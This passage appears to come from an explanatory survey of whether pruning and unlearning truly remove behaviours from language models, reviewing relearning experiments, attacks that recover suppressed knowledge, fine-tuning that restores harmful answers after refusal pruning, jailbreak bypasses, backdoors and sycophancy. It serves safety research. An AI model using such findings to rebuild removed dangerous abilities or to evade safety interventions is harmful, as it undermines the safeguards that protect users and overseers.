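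They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two models behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The same happened when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division. So a model can behave almost exactly as if it had never learned a skill and still have most of what it needs to perform it.

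A substitute test for facts needs no second model. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes retraining models on 10% or 30% of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then testing them on the rest. The models recovered much of the rest, which must have come from the weights because the retraining examples did not contain it. The test works less well for a style of response such as flattery, because a few examples can teach the whole style from scratch.

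### A concept that came back within two epochs

Lo, Cohen and Barez ran the best-known retraining experiment on pruned language models in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024). They fine-tuned three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, zeroed the weights of the top half, and retrained the models on the same task.

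The scores below are F1 scores averaged over three runs. F1 accounts for both missed names and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| | DistilBERT, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
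| Retrained, 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| Retrained, 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its performance after pruning, but two epochs of retraining restored most of what it had lost. Lo and colleagues also tracked where the concept of place names reappeared. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer had the largest share (22%) of the neurons most responsive to place names. After retraining, its share was 9%, and the largest share (20%) was two layers earlier. The concept also moved to earlier layers in DistilGPT2, while in GPT-2 it spread fairly evenly across layers.

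The neurons that took over the concept had often responded to related words before. One DistilBERT neuron initially responded most to words including "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, it responded to "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". After eight, it responded to "Maltese", "Malaysian" and, again, "Bronze". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to relearn the concept, but warn that the relationship is loose.

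This experiment shows that pruning half the neurons did not stop a model from relearning a concept, but it is much weaker evidence that the concept remained after pruning. The retraining data contained labelled place names, so the model could have learned the concept again from those. The experiment also included no comparison model that lacked the concept. The original DistilBERT needed only three epochs to learn the task, so recovering in two is not much faster.

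Random pruning damaged DistilGPT2 more than pruning concept neurons did, but the randomly pruned model gained more in two epochs (0.111 against 0.069). The comparison therefore does not support Lo and colleagues, who take the slower recovery after random pruning as a sign that models respond in a special way to losing concept neurons.

### Retraining a model that had lost harmful responses

Orgad and colleagues pruned three chat models to remove harmful responses, then fine-tuned each pruned model and an unpruned copy on a small number of harmful answers. According to an automatic grader, this largely restored the behaviour in the pruned models, although they still scored lower than the unpruned copies.

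The grader overestimated the recovery. Some answers had the headings, numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful answer but little that anyone could use. When asked for a tool that writes fake reviews, the pruned Llama gave only a name and a one-sentence description of the tool. The grader scored this 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.95 for the unpruned model's detailed specification. When asked for a poem praising a genocide, the pruned model wrote one condemning it.

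The researchers therefore had another language model rate how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, from 1 to 10. The unpruned models' median rating was 9. The pruned models' ratings were lower, with more between 1 and 4.

Orgad and colleagues infer that pruning disrupts how a model produces harmful answers without erasing the knowledge behind them. The small size of the training set supports this, because a few examples cannot supply the facts needed to answer many other requests. A model that gives specific answers to those requests after training must already have had the facts.

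The content may be missing because pruning removed some knowledge, because it damaged the model's ability to write long, detailed answers, or because the retraining was too short. Retraining for longer would help to distinguish these explanations, as would running the same test on detailed but harmless answers. The experiment also doesn't show whether retraining restored access to the old mechanism or built a new one, because every model in it had learned to write harmful answers at some point.

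### How a behaviour returns

The simplest way a pruned behaviour can return is through redundancy, where the network has more than one route to the same behaviour. After pruning, Llama kept about half its harmful ability under the strongest method of bypassing refusals, so some routes evidently survived. Training can strengthen a route that already works a little more easily than it can build a new one. Models can also compensate without training, because some attention heads take over as soon as others fail.

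How easily a behaviour recovers after pruning also depends on how its weights are distributed across layers. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal by pruning only five to seven consecutive layers, or 11% to 16% of each model. Harmful responses depend on weights spread over many layers, so there are more places from which the behaviour can recover.

A model can also relearn a pruned concept without spare neurons. In Lo and colleagues' experiments, neurons took on place names while still responding to some of their earlier words. *Roots Beneath the Cut* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to revive pruned concepts in image generators without any data or retraining, which shows that the remaining weights still carried information about them.

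If the network is trained after pruning, the first step can move a pruned weight away from zero, because the gradient for a single weight in a linear layer does not depend on the weight's own value.

A completely removed neuron behaves differently. Let *w* be its incoming weights, *v* an outgoing weight and *h* its output, and let *d* be the rate at which the loss rises with v·h. The gradients are

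∂L/∂v = d · h

∂L/∂w = d · v · φ′ · x

where φ′ is the slope of the neuron's activation function. If the incoming weights, the bias and the outgoing weights are all zero, then *h* and *v* are zero (for the usual activation functions), and so are both gradients. The neuron stays off even if nothing holds it there. Any recovery has to happen elsewhere in the network.

### Whether it helps to hold the zeros fixed

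If pruned weights can grow back, an obvious precaution is to keep them at zero during later training. Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020), in *Compressing BERT*, tested the effect of this, though with ordinary magnitude pruning. They pruned BERT-base to sparsities of up to 90% and fine-tuned it on five language tasks, with the pruned weights either held at zero or free to change.

Between 40% and 60% sparsity, the model lost the same amount of accuracy whether its pruned weights were held at zero or freed to train again, even though the version with free weights trained for about four times as many epochs. Freeing the weights recovered some accuracy only at 70% sparsity and above. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the main damage at moderate sparsity came from deleting what the weights had stored. The task data did not contain that information, so freeing the weights did not help at that level.

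Keeping pruned weights at zero during later training matters mainly when so few weights remain that the network lacks room to learn. Targeted pruning removes far fewer weights than that. If it removes one weight in 100,000, the other 99.999% can still relearn the behaviour, so freezing the zeros probably adds little protection. It adds none against someone who has a copy of the weights, because they can unfreeze the zeros.

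The effects of pruning can still survive some later training, as they did in the experiments on emergent misalignment. However, the fine-tuning in those experiments trained the model only to give bad advice on one subject, not specifically to rebuild the broader misbehaviour.

### How durable other unlearning methods are

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model instead of zeroing weights, and their effects can often be reversed too. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports on an attack designed to recover hidden knowledge. When the knowledge came from pretraining and the unlearned model still did well on other tasks, the attack restored at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method tested.

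Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) show in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that it is hard to make removal both lasting and selective. They applied 100 successive unlearning requests to Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, using gradient ascent with three step sizes. Then they briefly retrained it on the forgotten data. The table shows the model's accuracy. Before unlearning, it was 78.9% on the data to be forgotten and 65.5% on other data.

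| Step size | Forgotten data, unlearned → retrained | Other data, unlearned → retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |

With the two smaller steps, the model seemed ruined but recovered completely. Accuracy on the other data also returned, although the retraining set did not include that data, so most of that ability must have remained in the weights. With the largest step, the loss was permanent and extended to everything else the model could do.

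Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size and spread of the changes. Small or local changes mostly distort the output and leave the internal signals recoverable, while large changes in many layers compound one another. By this reasoning, removing a tiny share of the weights should be easy to reverse. But Xu and colleagues did not test pruning, and setting even one super weight to zero can have a large effect.

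WAGLE, one of the methods in the study, came closer to lasting, selective removal. Like targeted pruning, it first identifies influential weights, but it then retrains them. In one test, accuracy on the forgotten data fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after retraining on unrelated text. Accuracy on other data fell by 14 percentage points, so the removal was not especially selective. The retraining was also mild. In the main experiments, which used other methods, retraining on a tenth of the forgotten data was enough to restore performance.

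Some unlearning methods resist retraining for longer than others. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) compares several by retraining on 200 forgotten examples. RMU, which pushes the model's internal signals in random directions, scored 10.9 on forgotten knowledge after unlearning and 48.7 after 50 steps of retraining. The paper's own method stayed at zero for 50 steps but reached 24.4 after 100. General ability also rose over the 100 steps, from 14.9 to 70.7 for RMU, which suggests that some of the apparent forgetting was general damage to the model.

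*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports that most unlearning methods lost their effect after one epoch of training on similar data, while a method that projects the model's internal signals remained effective through five epochs. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the weakness to ordinary unlearning mostly changing the strongest patterns in those signals, which retraining easily changes back. Its method targets weaker patterns instead. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that resists relearning better than older ones, but less well than a model retrained without the data to be forgotten.

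Fine-tuning and pruning may also fail for different reasons. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports that fine-tuning sometimes left an existing ability intact in small models and taught them an "inhibitor" that suppressed it, and that pruning could partly revive the ability. Targeted pruning removes some of the weights the behaviour depends on, which might make the removal more durable, but none of these studies compares the two methods directly. A fair test would remove the same behaviour from copies of one model by each method, retrain them on the same data, and include a model that never had the behaviour.

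### Making the removal last

In Lee and colleagues' experiment with English and Korean, the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly because its weights still held the language, while the model that started from random weights held none of it. As a remedy, they therefore suppressed the unwanted skill with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a fresh model on the suppressed model's outputs, a technique called *distillation*. The new model picked up the wanted skills and was much slower to relearn the unwanted one, in some cases nearly as slow as the oracle.

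Training a fresh model takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

Here θ stands for all the weights, *N* is random noise, α sets how much of the original is lost, and β scales the noise. When α is 0 the weights don't change, and when α and β are both 1 they are replaced with random ones. The damaged model is then repaired by training it to copy the outputs of the suppressed one. Higher values of α slowed relearning but made the repair take longer. At the method's strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% of the computation.

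The amount of noise mattered much less than α, and shrinking every weight without adding noise could also work. This method damages the whole model and then restores only what the suppressed model still does, whereas targeted pruning preserves the rest of the model, including anything else the behaviour could use.

A pruned model could replace the suppressed one in distillation, though Lee and colleagues did not try this. The new model would probably copy the pruned model's side effects too, such as refusing harmless questions about finance, and might copy any unwanted behaviour that pruning had left. In the arithmetic experiment, the unlearning method that was worst at separating wanted from unwanted skills also gave the least durable result after distillation.

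The results were less impressive on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. When used to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, the method consistently slowed relearning, but it also lowered accuracy on MMLU by 4.88% on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues suspect this was because they repaired the model on too little text, only 0.015% as much as in its original training data.

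### When a block is enough

If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, users can send prompts but cannot retrain the model, so a block has to withstand only prompts, including jailbreaks. The company's own later training is a greater risk. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored what two unlearning methods had suppressed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that training on text structured like the forgotten examples restores them more than training on text about the same subject, so the topic of new data is a poor guide to the risk. Pruning after all other training is therefore safer, as is repeating the removal tests after every update. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model, it needs stronger protection.

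Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain them. If pruning has only blocked a dangerous ability, retraining can restore it, possibly quickly. Filtering the training data or distilling the model offers better protection.

Whether blocking a behaviour is enough depends on the behaviour as well as on whether the weights are published. Few people would retrain a model to make it more sycophantic, so a block may be enough even in a published model, unless later training rewards flattery. Backdoors are also less likely to return by accident, because clean training data do not contain the trigger. In the Fine-Pruning experiments, further training on clean data lowered the attack success rate. Private data is harder to protect this way, because a person's phone number can remain in published weights even if the model no longer gives it in reply to ordinary questions.
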